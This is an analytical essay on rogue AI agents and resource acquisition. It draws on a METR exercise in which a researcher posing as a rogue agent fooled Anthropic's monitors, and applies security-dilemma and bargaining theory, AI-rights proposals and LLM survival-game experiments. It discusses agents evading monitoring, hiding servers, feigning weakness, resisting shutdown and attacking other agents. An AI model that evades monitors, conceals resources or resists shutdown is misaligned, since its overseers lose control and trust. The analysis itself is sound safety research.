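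80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a career-advice nonprofit, explains what "small" means here. An agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could use. At Anthropic, that could be enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

As part of this work, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue agent. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. The best models at the time relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes.

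Rein didn't expect the monitors to catch any particular rogue action. But an agent has to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful, and he estimated that the company would discover the agent within days, or weeks at most. As an illustration, if each action had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of discovery would be 63 percent after 100 actions and more than 99 percent after 500. Taking more actions therefore raises an operation's risk of discovery, even if it uses no additional servers.

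A larger unauthorized operation is harder for an agent to hide. 80,000 Hours lists cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring among the obstacles a spreading deployment would face. In an investigation, all of these records would have to be consistent with one another. Anthropic's best internal models also seemed to be poor judges of which plans would work. When METR gave them 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, they did little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

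Agents also couldn't reliably earn the money for a larger operation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. An agent that steals compute doesn't need an income, but the theft gives the compute's owner a reason to look for the agent.

METR's findings support the view that a larger operation is easier to find, at least inside a company that is looking for one. The company controls the processors and most of the records, and it can order an investigation. On the open internet, the evidence is scattered among cloud companies, banks and utilities, often in different countries. An operation might last longer there because investigators would first have to gather and combine that evidence.

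The companies also had some influence over the process. They could withdraw without METR announcing it and could redact nonpublic information. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

Its conclusions describe agents from February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so these conclusions are a weak guide to what agents can do by the end of the year. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a different question, how much AI speeds up research.

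### Why many illegal businesses stay small

Illegal businesses run by people also have to choose between growth and concealment. The economist Peter Reuter studied illegal gambling and loansharking in New York and argued in *Disorganized Crime* (1983) that illegality tends to keep such businesses small. Each additional employee is another person who could inform on the business, courts won't enforce its contracts, and the police can seize what it owns.

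Copies of an AI agent may be less tempted than human accomplices to inform on each other for a reward or a reduced sentence. But police who seize a server with a working copy can study its behavior as often as they like, and the other copies will probably behave in much the same way. If the agent hires people to look after its hardware, they could inform on it too.

*The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) compares how drug traffickers and terrorists trade efficiency against security. Traffickers need a steady income, so they have to stay in frequent contact, which exposes them. A terrorist group preparing a single attack can wait and keep contact to a minimum. An agent that pays monthly rent on its servers is more like the traffickers, since it can't stop working for long without losing its compute.

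Some criminal organizations grow large anyway, partly because they can buy protection. In 2023, a US jury convicted Genaro García Luna, formerly Mexico's top security official, of taking millions of dollars in bribes from the Sinaloa drug cartel. A street dealer could not have afforded those bribes. Suppose protection costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the business. That is half the income of a business that earns $10 million, but only 0.5 percent of the income of one that earns $1 billion. The burden share could then be highest for a medium-sized operation that is too big to hide but earns too little to buy protection.

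An AI agent might get similar protection without bribing anyone. A hosting company that profits from the agent's business has a reason not to ask many questions, and the police may not bother with the agent if it pays its bills and does no visible harm. But this protection lasts only while it suits the people who provide it. An agent that relied on it instead of hiding would be easy to find once they changed their minds.

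## The security dilemma between an AI agent and the people who can stop it

People who tolerate an AI agent today may decide to stop it as it gains resources, even if it has done them no harm. The agent may have rented extra servers only to protect itself, but its operator and the police can't be sure of that, and waiting to find out could be dangerous.

This is the security dilemma, with an agent and people in place of states. John Herz introduced the term in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups with no higher authority to protect them. Each gathers power because it fears attack, which frightens the others into gathering more, even if none of them is greedy.

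Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If Britain built one too, it would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Jervis points out that the memo never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

### Jervis's four worlds

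How severe the dilemma becomes depends, for Jervis, on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance. When defense has the advantage, a state can answer its neighbor's new weapons with a smaller purchase of its own, so an arms race tends to die down. The other is whether outsiders can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. A fort can't advance into the neighbor's territory, so a state that builds only forts makes itself safer without threatening anyone. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

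| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive steps look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get some warning | "Doubly stable" |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history defense had the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, where offense has the advantage and the weapons still look alike, because its leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In a model by Bressler and colleagues, states do worst somewhere between strong defense and strong offense, so a growing offensive advantage doesn't always make them worse off.

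The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that no definition cleanly separates offensive from defensive weapons, since defenses can support an attack. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. But he thinks the distinction is clear enough in many cases to be useful.

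### Whether an observer could tell a backup from an escape

An agent that rents a second server to keep a backup also becomes harder to switch off, and an observer who sees only the rental can't tell whether that was the purpose.

Jervis describes several clues that governments use in such cases, including whether an acquisition has any peaceful use and whether it exceeds what defense requires. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted the new arms for. Jervis adds that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

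The peaceful-use test works poorly for compute, because nearly all compute has a peaceful use. An observer can learn more from how much compute an agent holds. One spare server is a plausible backup for an agent that needs one server, but a thousand would be hard to explain.

Money is even harder to judge, since a reserve of $50,000 could pay for security software or a break-in. Observers learn little about its purpose until the agent spends it, and by then they may have little time to respond.

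Access is often easier to classify as defensive or offensive, because a permission usually allows a specific action. A login that can only add files to a backup folder is mainly defensive, like a fort. Administrator rights over the system that monitors the agent are useful mainly for disabling that system, unless the agent's job is to maintain it. A general administrator account could be used for defense or offense.

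Secrecy about any of the three resources is a warning sign, though an agent also has to hide its passwords from thieves. It has no such reason to hide a server from an operator it trusts. An operator should therefore worry more about finding one undisclosed server than about a request for ten.

If an agent took steps to protect itself from its operator, recognizing those steps as defensive wouldn't reassure the operator. The operator's safety depends on being able to stop the agent, so anything that reliably prevents this makes the operator less safe, however peaceful the agent's reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position during the Cold War. Each relied on being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation, so a system that protected one country's cities from missiles threatened the other, because the protected country could then attack without fearing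 retaliation. Jervis calls this a reversal of common sense, in which the offensive weapons are the ones that provide defense.

When an agent runs only on its operator's machines, attack has the advantage, since the operator can stop the agent in a minute. If the agent spreads to hidden servers in several countries, defense may gain the advantage. The operator has the best chance of stopping the agent before it spreads, and so has a reason to react to small and ambiguous signs that it might.

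How quickly a company has to react to its agent depends on what the company could lose. Jervis observes that states have time to wait for clear evidence if a surprise attack can't destroy them. A company can also wait if its agent drafts newsletters, but probably not if the agent runs a power plant.

*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies the same four worlds to a different relationship, that between competing AI organizations, and places it in the doubly dangerous world. Similar experiments can serve both safety research and research that makes AI more capable, so outsiders can't easily tell which an organization is investing in.

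### Why the two sides might not make a deal

The security dilemma explains why two parties might fear each other, but fear alone doesn't explain why they would fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that fighting destroys things both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they don't reach it.

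Suppose an agent and the people who could stop it both want to control resources worth 100. A fight costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of winning, it expects 10 − 10 = 0 from a fight, while people expect 90 − 10 = 80. Any deal that gives the agent between 0 and 20, and people the rest, is at least as good for both sides as fighting. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

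Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. He is less persuaded that some disputes can't be divided, since the parties can usually add a payment or link the dispute to another issue. An operator could pause an agent for a week or halve its budget, for example, so even a dispute over shutdown may be divisible.

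In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. He argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely.

In the example, people will give the agent at most 20. If the agent mistakenly believes it has a 40 percent chance of winning, it expects to get 30 from a fight and will refuse that offer. No deal is possible whenever the agent's estimate of its chances exceeds the people's estimate by more than 20 percentage points, because the disagreement is then larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

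Goldstein lists many reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People may also refuse to believe that an AI system could win. If they put their own chance at 100 percent, they expect 90 from a fight and will offer at most 10, so an agent that puts its own chance above 20 percent will reject any offer. Agents can also be wrong. The Anthropic models that METR tested could hardly tell effective plans for evading the company's monitoring from ineffective ones.

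People can't determine an agent's strength just by asking it, because the agent may have a reason to appear weak to avoid early shutdown or strong to win concessions.

### Acting before the agent grows

Even if both sides know the odds, they may fail to agree when those odds are about to change. For example, both sides might expect the agent's chance of winning to rise from 10 percent now to 60 percent next year because it is acquiring more servers and money.

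| | Now (10% chance) | Next year (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| People expect from a fight | 80 | 30 |
| Agent expects from a fight | 0 | 50 |
| Most that people can get from a deal | 100 | 50 |
| Most that the agent can get from a deal | 20 | 70 |

People expect 80 if they act now but can secure at most 50 if they wait, because next year the agent won't accept less than the 50 it could expect from fighting. They therefore have a reason to attack an agent that is still weak and may not have threatened anyone.

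The agent would be better off if it could make a binding promise. A fight now is worth nothing to it, whereas if people believed a permanent promise to take no more than 10, it could have 10 and leave them 90. But next year the agent could break the promise and demand 50, and no court could enforce the original terms. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, rather than the growth itself, causes preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

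Growth can therefore raise an agent's defensive burden before the new resources arrive. To make people prefer waiting, the agent would need at least a 40 percent chance of winning today, which would make a fight now worth no more than 50 to them. In the ratio contest with a decisiveness of 1, raising that chance from 10 to 40 percent takes six times the defensive spending if people's spending stays the same. An agent that still needs next year's servers probably couldn't afford that.

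People prefer to act now only if growth will raise the agent's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, which is again the total that both sides would lose by fighting. A rise from 10 to 25 percent leaves room for a deal. But if each side would lose only 1 by fighting, a rise of more than two points would be enough. An operator that can shut an agent down with almost no loss today, but might not be able to next year, has little reason to tolerate even modest growth.

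The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep the peace when power shifts gradually, because they can adjust the terms as they go. AI's power may grow too quickly for that. Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to grow faster still if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

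Some deals would shift the balance of power. Israel and its neighbors had trouble bargaining over the Golan Heights because whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next war. Goldstein thinks an off-switch raises the same difficulty, because accepting one would weaken the agent in every later dispute. He also sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power somewhat. The example suggests he is too pessimistic. People can live with a small enough shift. A cap that kept the agent's chance of winning below 30 percent, for instance, would remove their reason to attack if they could verify it, but verification would be hard.

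Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to keep small. Human enemies often respect clear limits, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, because each side can punish the other in kind. An AI system may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for its restraint, and its data centers may be in human cities. He proposes, among other things, giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. For a small agent, the equivalent of a limited war would be losing one account but keeping the rest. If the agent expects every dispute to end in complete shutdown, it has a reason to defend even a minor password as if its survival depended on it.

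### Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose a way to make peace worth more to both sides. They start from a game in which people and AI systems each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it to have different goals.

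| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets more by attacking too (1,000 instead of 0). If people ignore it, the AI still gets more by attacking (5,000 instead of 3,000). People face the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

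Salib and Goldstein think current law makes this outcome likely. An AI system is its company's property, and a company will want to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The government would take the company's side if the system resisted. Threatening the system with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst.

They also reject a simple right not to be shut down. Such a right makes AI systems better off only by making people worse off, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that people would honor it for long. It also works only for some payoffs. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling, which would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by ignoring the right.

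Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. They cite a study finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

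The model leaves out discounting, the lower weight that people and firms give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But if each trade counts for a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 percent. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 percent a year with one trade a day, which is generous, but only about 0.7 percent a year with one trade a month. Any chance that the relationship will end, for instance because a company replaces the system, has the same effect. The proposal therefore depends on trade being frequent or valuable, as Salib and Goldstein expect it to be.

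Trade also doesn't make peace certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking first, since 1,000 is more than 0. Suppose the other side will either attack at once or trade indefinitely. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. The rights thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into what Jervis calls a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers cooperation but fear can still prevent it. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they cooperate, but who may each run after a rabbit because they don't trust the others.

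One objection to the proposal is that people will soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails in that case, but they think human labor could stay valuable even if AI systems become better at everything. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, it may gain by paying a person $20 to do an hour's work that it could do itself in ten minutes. Comparative advantage means that some trade would benefit both sides, but the wage might be too low to live on, and the AI system might gain more by taking people's land and power plants than by trading with them.

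Another reply is that property rights would help AI systems accumulate the resources that make them dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI system with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines, and that trade gives people a reason to accept its growth. In the earlier example, people expected 80 from acting early and at most 50 from waiting, so they would need to gain at least 30 from trade for waiting to be worthwhile. They would need even more if trade made the agent stronger.

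The results also depend on payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose for illustration. They acknowledge that other plausible payoffs would produce a different game, and that they treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on their game, notes that almost nobody else has formally modeled conflict between people and AI systems. The game also excludes AI systems that people can reliably control, which Salib and Goldstein think include today's, so we can learn little from it about a purchasing agent with 50,000 dollars.

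### How far an agent resembles a state

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in the 1990s that a true security dilemma requires parties who want only security. If one of them wants to take what others have, greed causes the conflict. Jervis's own account starts from a similar premise. Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that it concerns states that end up in competition or at war even though their goals are basically compatible.

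An agent may meet this condition with respect to thieves but not its operator. If it adds servers to survive a break-in, and this unintentionally makes it harder to switch off, the agent and its operator have compatible goals but still face a real dilemma. They could solve it by putting an off-switch on every server. If the agent adds servers to survive being switched off, their goals are incompatible and Schweller's objection applies.

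The best reply to Schweller is that people often can't tell whether the other side wants only security. That uncertainty is enough to produce the fear and the early attacks, even if every party does want only security. The dilemma can therefore still describe how people might treat a harmless agent. But a dispute over whether people may switch the agent off is still a real conflict rather than a misunderstanding.

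Another objection is that an operator has rightful authority over its agent, while no state has such authority over another. Jervis says people within a country can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals, partly because they have a government to protect them. An authorized agent can likewise ask its operator for better security instead of acquiring it secretly.

Authority doesn't always remove the dilemma. Jervis applies it to a police officer in a dark alley who meets a suspect holding what looks like a weapon. The officer has authority, but each may still shoot out of fear of the other. Authority does change how they can escape the dilemma, because the suspect can put up his hands and expect to live, while a state that surrenders may lose its independence for good.

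An agent that accepts shutdown has no defensive burden against its operator. Its growth gives the operator no reason to act early, because the operator can stop it next year as easily as today. In the example, the agent's chance of winning stays at zero however many servers it acquires. An agent that accepts shutdown may end up with more resources than one that resists, since an operator can safely give it more.

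An agent that accepts shutdown still has to guard against impostors by checking that the order comes from its operator. If it obeys any shutdown order, it is easy to sabotage. The thief who took AIXBT's money did so by giving it instructions through its own dashboard. The operator also has to believe that the agent accepts shutdown, and a hostile agent would claim the same. Even an honest agent can't guarantee that its successors will accept shutdown. Jervis notes that leaders can't bind those who come after them, and a company may retrain an agent several times a year.

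If an agent has hostile aims, there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and reassuring it would only give it time to grow. Some famous conflicts may have been like this. In *Introduction*, the historian Gavin recalls being stunned to realize that Jervis didn't think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. Fearon's argument still applies to such conflicts, because settling would spare even bitter enemies some of the losses of fighting. But a settlement needs terms that both sides can enforce, and better communication can't provide them.

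People have to decide whether to shut down an agent without knowing if it is hostile. Suppose a harmless agent is worth 100 to them if they leave it running, while a hostile one would leave them with at most 50 next year. Shutting it down now leaves them with 80 in either case, because they have to fight a hostile agent and lose the work of a harmless one. They should wait only if they think the agent is less than 40 percent likely to be hostile. At 50 percent, they would shut it down even if it was in fact harmless.

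More servers wouldn't help the harmless agent, since they would probably make people more suspicious. Evidence that a hostile agent couldn't easily fake would help more. For example, an operator might test whether the agent still shuts down when it appears that nobody would notice a refusal. If the result lowered the operator's estimate of the probability that the agent is hostile from 50 to 30 percent, the operator could leave it running. But a hostile agent that recognized the test could also pass it, so the operator would have to judge how likely that was.

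## Whether defense creates a need for further acquisition

An AI agent that rents a spare server to survive a break-in has another server to protect. If it rents a third in case thieves break into the second, its operator may become suspicious and tighten security, and then the agent may want a fourth. If this continued, even an agent with a modest task would never stop acquiring resources, because it could never finish protecting what it already had.

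This escalation argument has four premises:

1. Acquiring resources raises the agent's absolute burden.
2. The agent meets the higher burden by acquiring more resources.
3. The new resources need defense too, or they provoke others into doing more against the agent.
4. The process doesn't settle at any level.

Acquisition often raises the absolute burden. Ten accounts usually take more guarding than one, and a larger balance can attract more skilled thieves. There are exceptions, such as a second server in another city that makes the agent's files harder to destroy, but the argument doesn't depend on every acquisition raising the burden. The argument's other premises are more doubtful.

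### Whether new resources pay for their own defense

As long as the marginal burden is below 1, an agent can cover the extra defense with only part of the new resources. Its burden has grown, but it doesn't need to acquire anything else.

If the marginal burden is 1.1, defending 100 new units of resources takes 110 units, which leaves the agent 10 short. Acquiring another 100 of the same kind would leave it 20 short, so it would do better to give up the new resources.

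Defense creates a need for further acquisition only in special cases, which is a problem for the escalation argument. Either new resources provide enough to cover their own defense, and the agent doesn't need more, or they don't, and acquiring more of the same makes its position worse. An agent too small to maintain basic protection has to grow until it can, though it can then stop. An agent whose task takes a fixed amount of resources has to replace whatever defense uses up. And some resources protect an agent's other holdings so well that they are worth acquiring for that reason alone.

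### The internal loop

Suppose an agent's task needs a fixed 100 usable units, and every unit the agent holds takes half a unit to defend, including the units it uses for defense. It needs 50 units to defend the 100, 25 to defend the 50, 12.5 to defend the 25, and so on, so the total it needs approaches 200.

In general, if *X* is the usable amount, *m* the defense needed per unit and *T* the total, then *T* = *X* + *mT*, which gives

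*T* = *X* / (1 − *m*).

| Defense needed per unit (*m*) | Total needed for 100 usable units | Used for defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 111 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 1 or more | no finite amount | – |

If *m* is below 1, the agent acquires more than its task requires and then stops. An operator who expected it to use 100 units would still be alarmed to find it holding 1,000. When *m* is close to 1, small differences in *m* greatly change the total, so an agent that slightly overestimates the danger could acquire ten times what it needs.

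At 1 or above, no amount of resources can provide the level of safety the agent wants, and an agent that understood this would not start acquiring them for that purpose. An agent would keep growing forever only if it kept pursuing that level of safety anyway.

The formula probably exaggerates the loop, because much of what an agent spends on defense needs no defending. Once it has paid a security company, for example, a thief can't steal that money from it. A backup server, on the other hand, contains the same files as the original and needs as much protection. If only a fraction *q* of the defensive units need defending, the required defense is

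*D* = *mX* / (1 − *qm*).

With *m* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, the agent needs about 110 units of defense instead of 900. Even with *m* at 1.1, it needs only about 141. The required defense now grows without limit only if *qm* reaches 1.

The defense needed per unit can also change as the agent grows. It falls if most of the cost is a fence or a security team that can cover more servers at no extra cost. It rises if the agent has to keep every server hidden. Suppose it rises in step with size, from 0.25 when the agent holds 100 units to 0.5 when it holds 200 and 0.75 when it holds 300. The agent then has 75 usable units at the first size, 100 at the second and 75 again at the third. Its best size is 200, and beyond that point growth takes away more than it adds. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

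### The external loop

Even if an agent can easily defend its new resources, other parties may respond to them. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled this kind of response in the 1930s, as Europe was rearming. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two sides. In his equations, they change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of existing arms discourages a side from adding more. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a side to arm even if the other had no arms.

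Suppose one side adds a unit of arms. The other eventually responds with *l*/*b* units, and the first answers each of those with *k*/*a* units, so the original unit leads the first side to add *kl*/*ab* more. The race settles only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, because each round is then smaller than the one before, whereas each round is larger if *ab* is less than *kl*.

The table applies this to an agent and its operator, using illustrative values. It sets *a* and *b* to 1 and *g* and *h* to 10, so each side would hold 10 units if neither reacted to the other.

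| Agent's reaction (*k*) | Operator's reaction (*l*) | Product | Agent settles at | Operator settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | never | never |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | about 57 | about 16 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

In the first two rows, the race multiplies each side's holdings by 2 and by 10, as the internal loop does when *m* is 0.5 or 0.9. One calm party can be enough to prevent a spiral. In the fourth row, the agent responds to every new security measure with three units of its own, but the race still settles because the operator hardly reacts. The last row describes an agent that accepts shutdown and therefore doesn't respond to its operator's security measures, so there is no spiral however nervous the operator is.

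Thieves don't fit these equations well, because many respond to better locks by looking for another target. The external loop mainly concerns authorities and rivals.

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. By his figures, the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew by about £6 million in 1910, £10 million in 1911, £24 million in 1912 and £50 million in 1913. Each increase was roughly double the last, as the equations predict when reaction outweighs restraint. But four increases are very little evidence, and many other formulas would fit them.

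Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they didn't stop to think. Neither side in the model can run out of money, foresee the spiral or attack. Real parties can do all three, so a race that would never settle in the model will end somehow in practice. An operator that expects its agent to keep acquiring resources has a reason to shut it down early, which is much worse for the agent than an expensive standoff.

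### Gains that lead to further gains

The escalation argument is most plausible for resources that help an agent take or keep other resources. Political scientists call this property cumulativity, which Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, define as the degree to which control of one resource enables control of another. His examples include buffer territory, industry that a state can convert to military use, and a reputation for carrying out threats. For an AI agent, an email account that can reset its other passwords is much more cumulative than a login that only shows a supplier's prices.

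According to *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998), resources are more cumulative when conquest is easy. A state can then turn a small gain into a larger one, and a small loss can lead to its destruction. States therefore compete harder for anything that gives them power and resist each other's gains more fiercely. Each state's neighbors become more aggressive for the same reasons, which makes that state more aggressive too, and this can continue until no state accepts the status quo.

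How much a gain in strength matters depends on how much stronger an attacker must be to win. Suppose one state is twice as strong as another, and then their positions reverse. If an attacker must be three times as strong to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If 1.5 times is enough, the state that could have conquered the other can now be conquered by it. Likewise, an agent's extra servers could matter a great deal to its rivals or hardly at all.

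But Van Evera thinks that easy conquest is "more often imagined than real", which implies that resources are usually less cumulative than leaders believe. He makes similar claims in his lecture notes about the advantage of striking first and "windows", periods when a state seems to have to act before its position worsens. He quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide "from fear of death". Mistaken beliefs are still dangerous, because states that think conquest is easy act as if it were. In his case studies of Europe, ancient China and the United States, beliefs about the balance between offense and defense had larger effects than the actual balance.

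Fearon objected in a 1995 paper that easy conquest should make states more careful, since they could then lose everything in a war. Van Evera replies that the logic seems sound but that history has very few examples of policymakers who reasoned this way. An AI agent might reason this way. If its operator can shut it down in a minute, the agent could lose everything it has by seizing an extra server, so a cautious agent would leave the server alone.

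I doubt that Van Evera's skepticism about conquest carries over to computer access. According to Binance, the hackers who stole from it in October 2026 first got malicious software onto one engineer's computer. What they learned there about the developer team helped them take about $6.3 billion. Access can be cumulative in a way that a strip of land often isn't. An agent that sees this has a reason to want control of the systems around it, including ones it doesn't need for its task.

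### Empires on both sides of the argument

The historian John Galbraith described something close to the whole loop in a 1960 article on the "turbulent frontier" of the British Empire in nineteenth-century India, Malaya and South Africa. The government in London generally didn't want more territory, because governing it cost money. But its governors faced disorder just across their borders, and they kept annexing those areas to protect the settled ones. Each annexation created a new border with new disorder beyond it.

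London supplied much of the money and many of the troops for expansion, so the governors who decided to expand could treat an annexation as a cheap way to get a quieter frontier. An AI agent that spends its operator's money on protection is in the same position, and might keep buying protection long after the cost to the operator exceeds the benefit.

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) describes what happens when a state's commitments outgrow its economy, which he calls imperial overstretch. Habsburg Spain had silver from the Americas, but it also had enemies in the Netherlands, the Mediterranean, France and England, and its kings repeatedly defaulted on their debts. Overstretch is good evidence that growth can raise the absolute burden, and even the burden share. But Spain's wars exhausted it, and it couldn't acquire enough to catch up with its commitments, so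 its case is poor evidence for endless acquisition.

Peter Liberman reached a more favorable conclusion about conquest in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which studies occupied industrial societies, including Western Europe under the Nazis. He found that a ruthless occupier could extract far more than it spent on control. Modern economies were productive and easy to tax, and a fairly small force could intimidate a large population. In the terms used here, the marginal burden was well below 1. Germany didn't need to expand again to pay for guarding its conquests, though they gave it the means to do so.

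Liberman's accounting covers the cost of holding a conquered society, but not what a conqueror must spend to defend itself against everyone it has alarmed. Germany could hold France cheaply and still lose the war to a coalition that its conquests helped bring together. Similarly, an unauthorized agent could easily manage the servers it has taken and still be shut down when people search for whoever took them.

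### Ways out of the loop

An agent can avoid escalation by using resources it already has for defense. This leaves less for its task but avoids the alarm that acquiring more could cause. It can also give resources up, as the Roman emperor Hadrian did when he abandoned his predecessor's conquests in Mesopotamia soon after coming to power in 117. An agent can delete a login it rarely uses without the humiliation an emperor may face in retreating.

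Staying small avoids much of the external loop, as long as the agent can still maintain basic protection. A small agent can get what it lacks through trade. If it rents compute by the hour, the cloud company guards the data center. Allies can also share the burden of defense. Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan helped Britain bring battleships home from East Asia. However, an ally can desert, and a cloud company can close the agent's account.

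Legal protection reduces the defensive burden even more for an authorized agent. Its operator, its bank and the courts already defend its holdings, so it can grow without buying much protection of its own.

Removing every rival would also end the need for defense, which is why Bostrom's singleton doesn't have this problem. But an agent that tried this would first have to survive the strongest response it could provoke, so its defensive burden would probably peak just before the last rivals were removed.

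An unauthorized agent has fewer of these options. No court will protect it, so its trading partners can cheat it safely. It can still economize, shed resources or stay small, unless its task requires a lot of resources at once. The escalation argument therefore applies best to an unauthorized agent with a large task, such as training a new AI model.

### Language-model agents in survival games

Researchers have put language-model agents into simulated worlds where the agents can gather resources, trade or attack. These experiments test parts of the escalation argument, though few let an agent buy protection.

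*Human Values Matter* (2026) classifies attacks in such a world by their purpose. An attack to get the minimum an agent needs to survive counts as self-preservation, while an attack by an agent that already has plenty counts as power-seeking. An agent caught in the escalation loop has plenty and wants more to protect it, so an observer using these categories would probably classify its attacks as power-seeking even though it acts out of fear.

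Whether agents stop once they have enough seems to depend on the model. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where moving and staying alive used up energy. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill others and take theirs. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they were well supplied and the population had reached its cap, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same rules.

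The researchers also tested extreme scarcity by starting two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Staying in place used one unit per turn, so killing the other agent would roughly double the survivor's remaining time. A second version added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence |
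|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five models that never attacked, shared its energy in 83 percent of the trials without the extra sentence, so scarcity alone doesn't make every model aggressive. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. The change in GPT-4o may therefore be a drop from five attacks to one. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in 12.

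Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, and asked them on every turn whom they wanted to attack. They did not tell the agents to survive, so they see a survival instinct in these results. But the results are weak evidence about what an agent would do if nobody had suggested violence.

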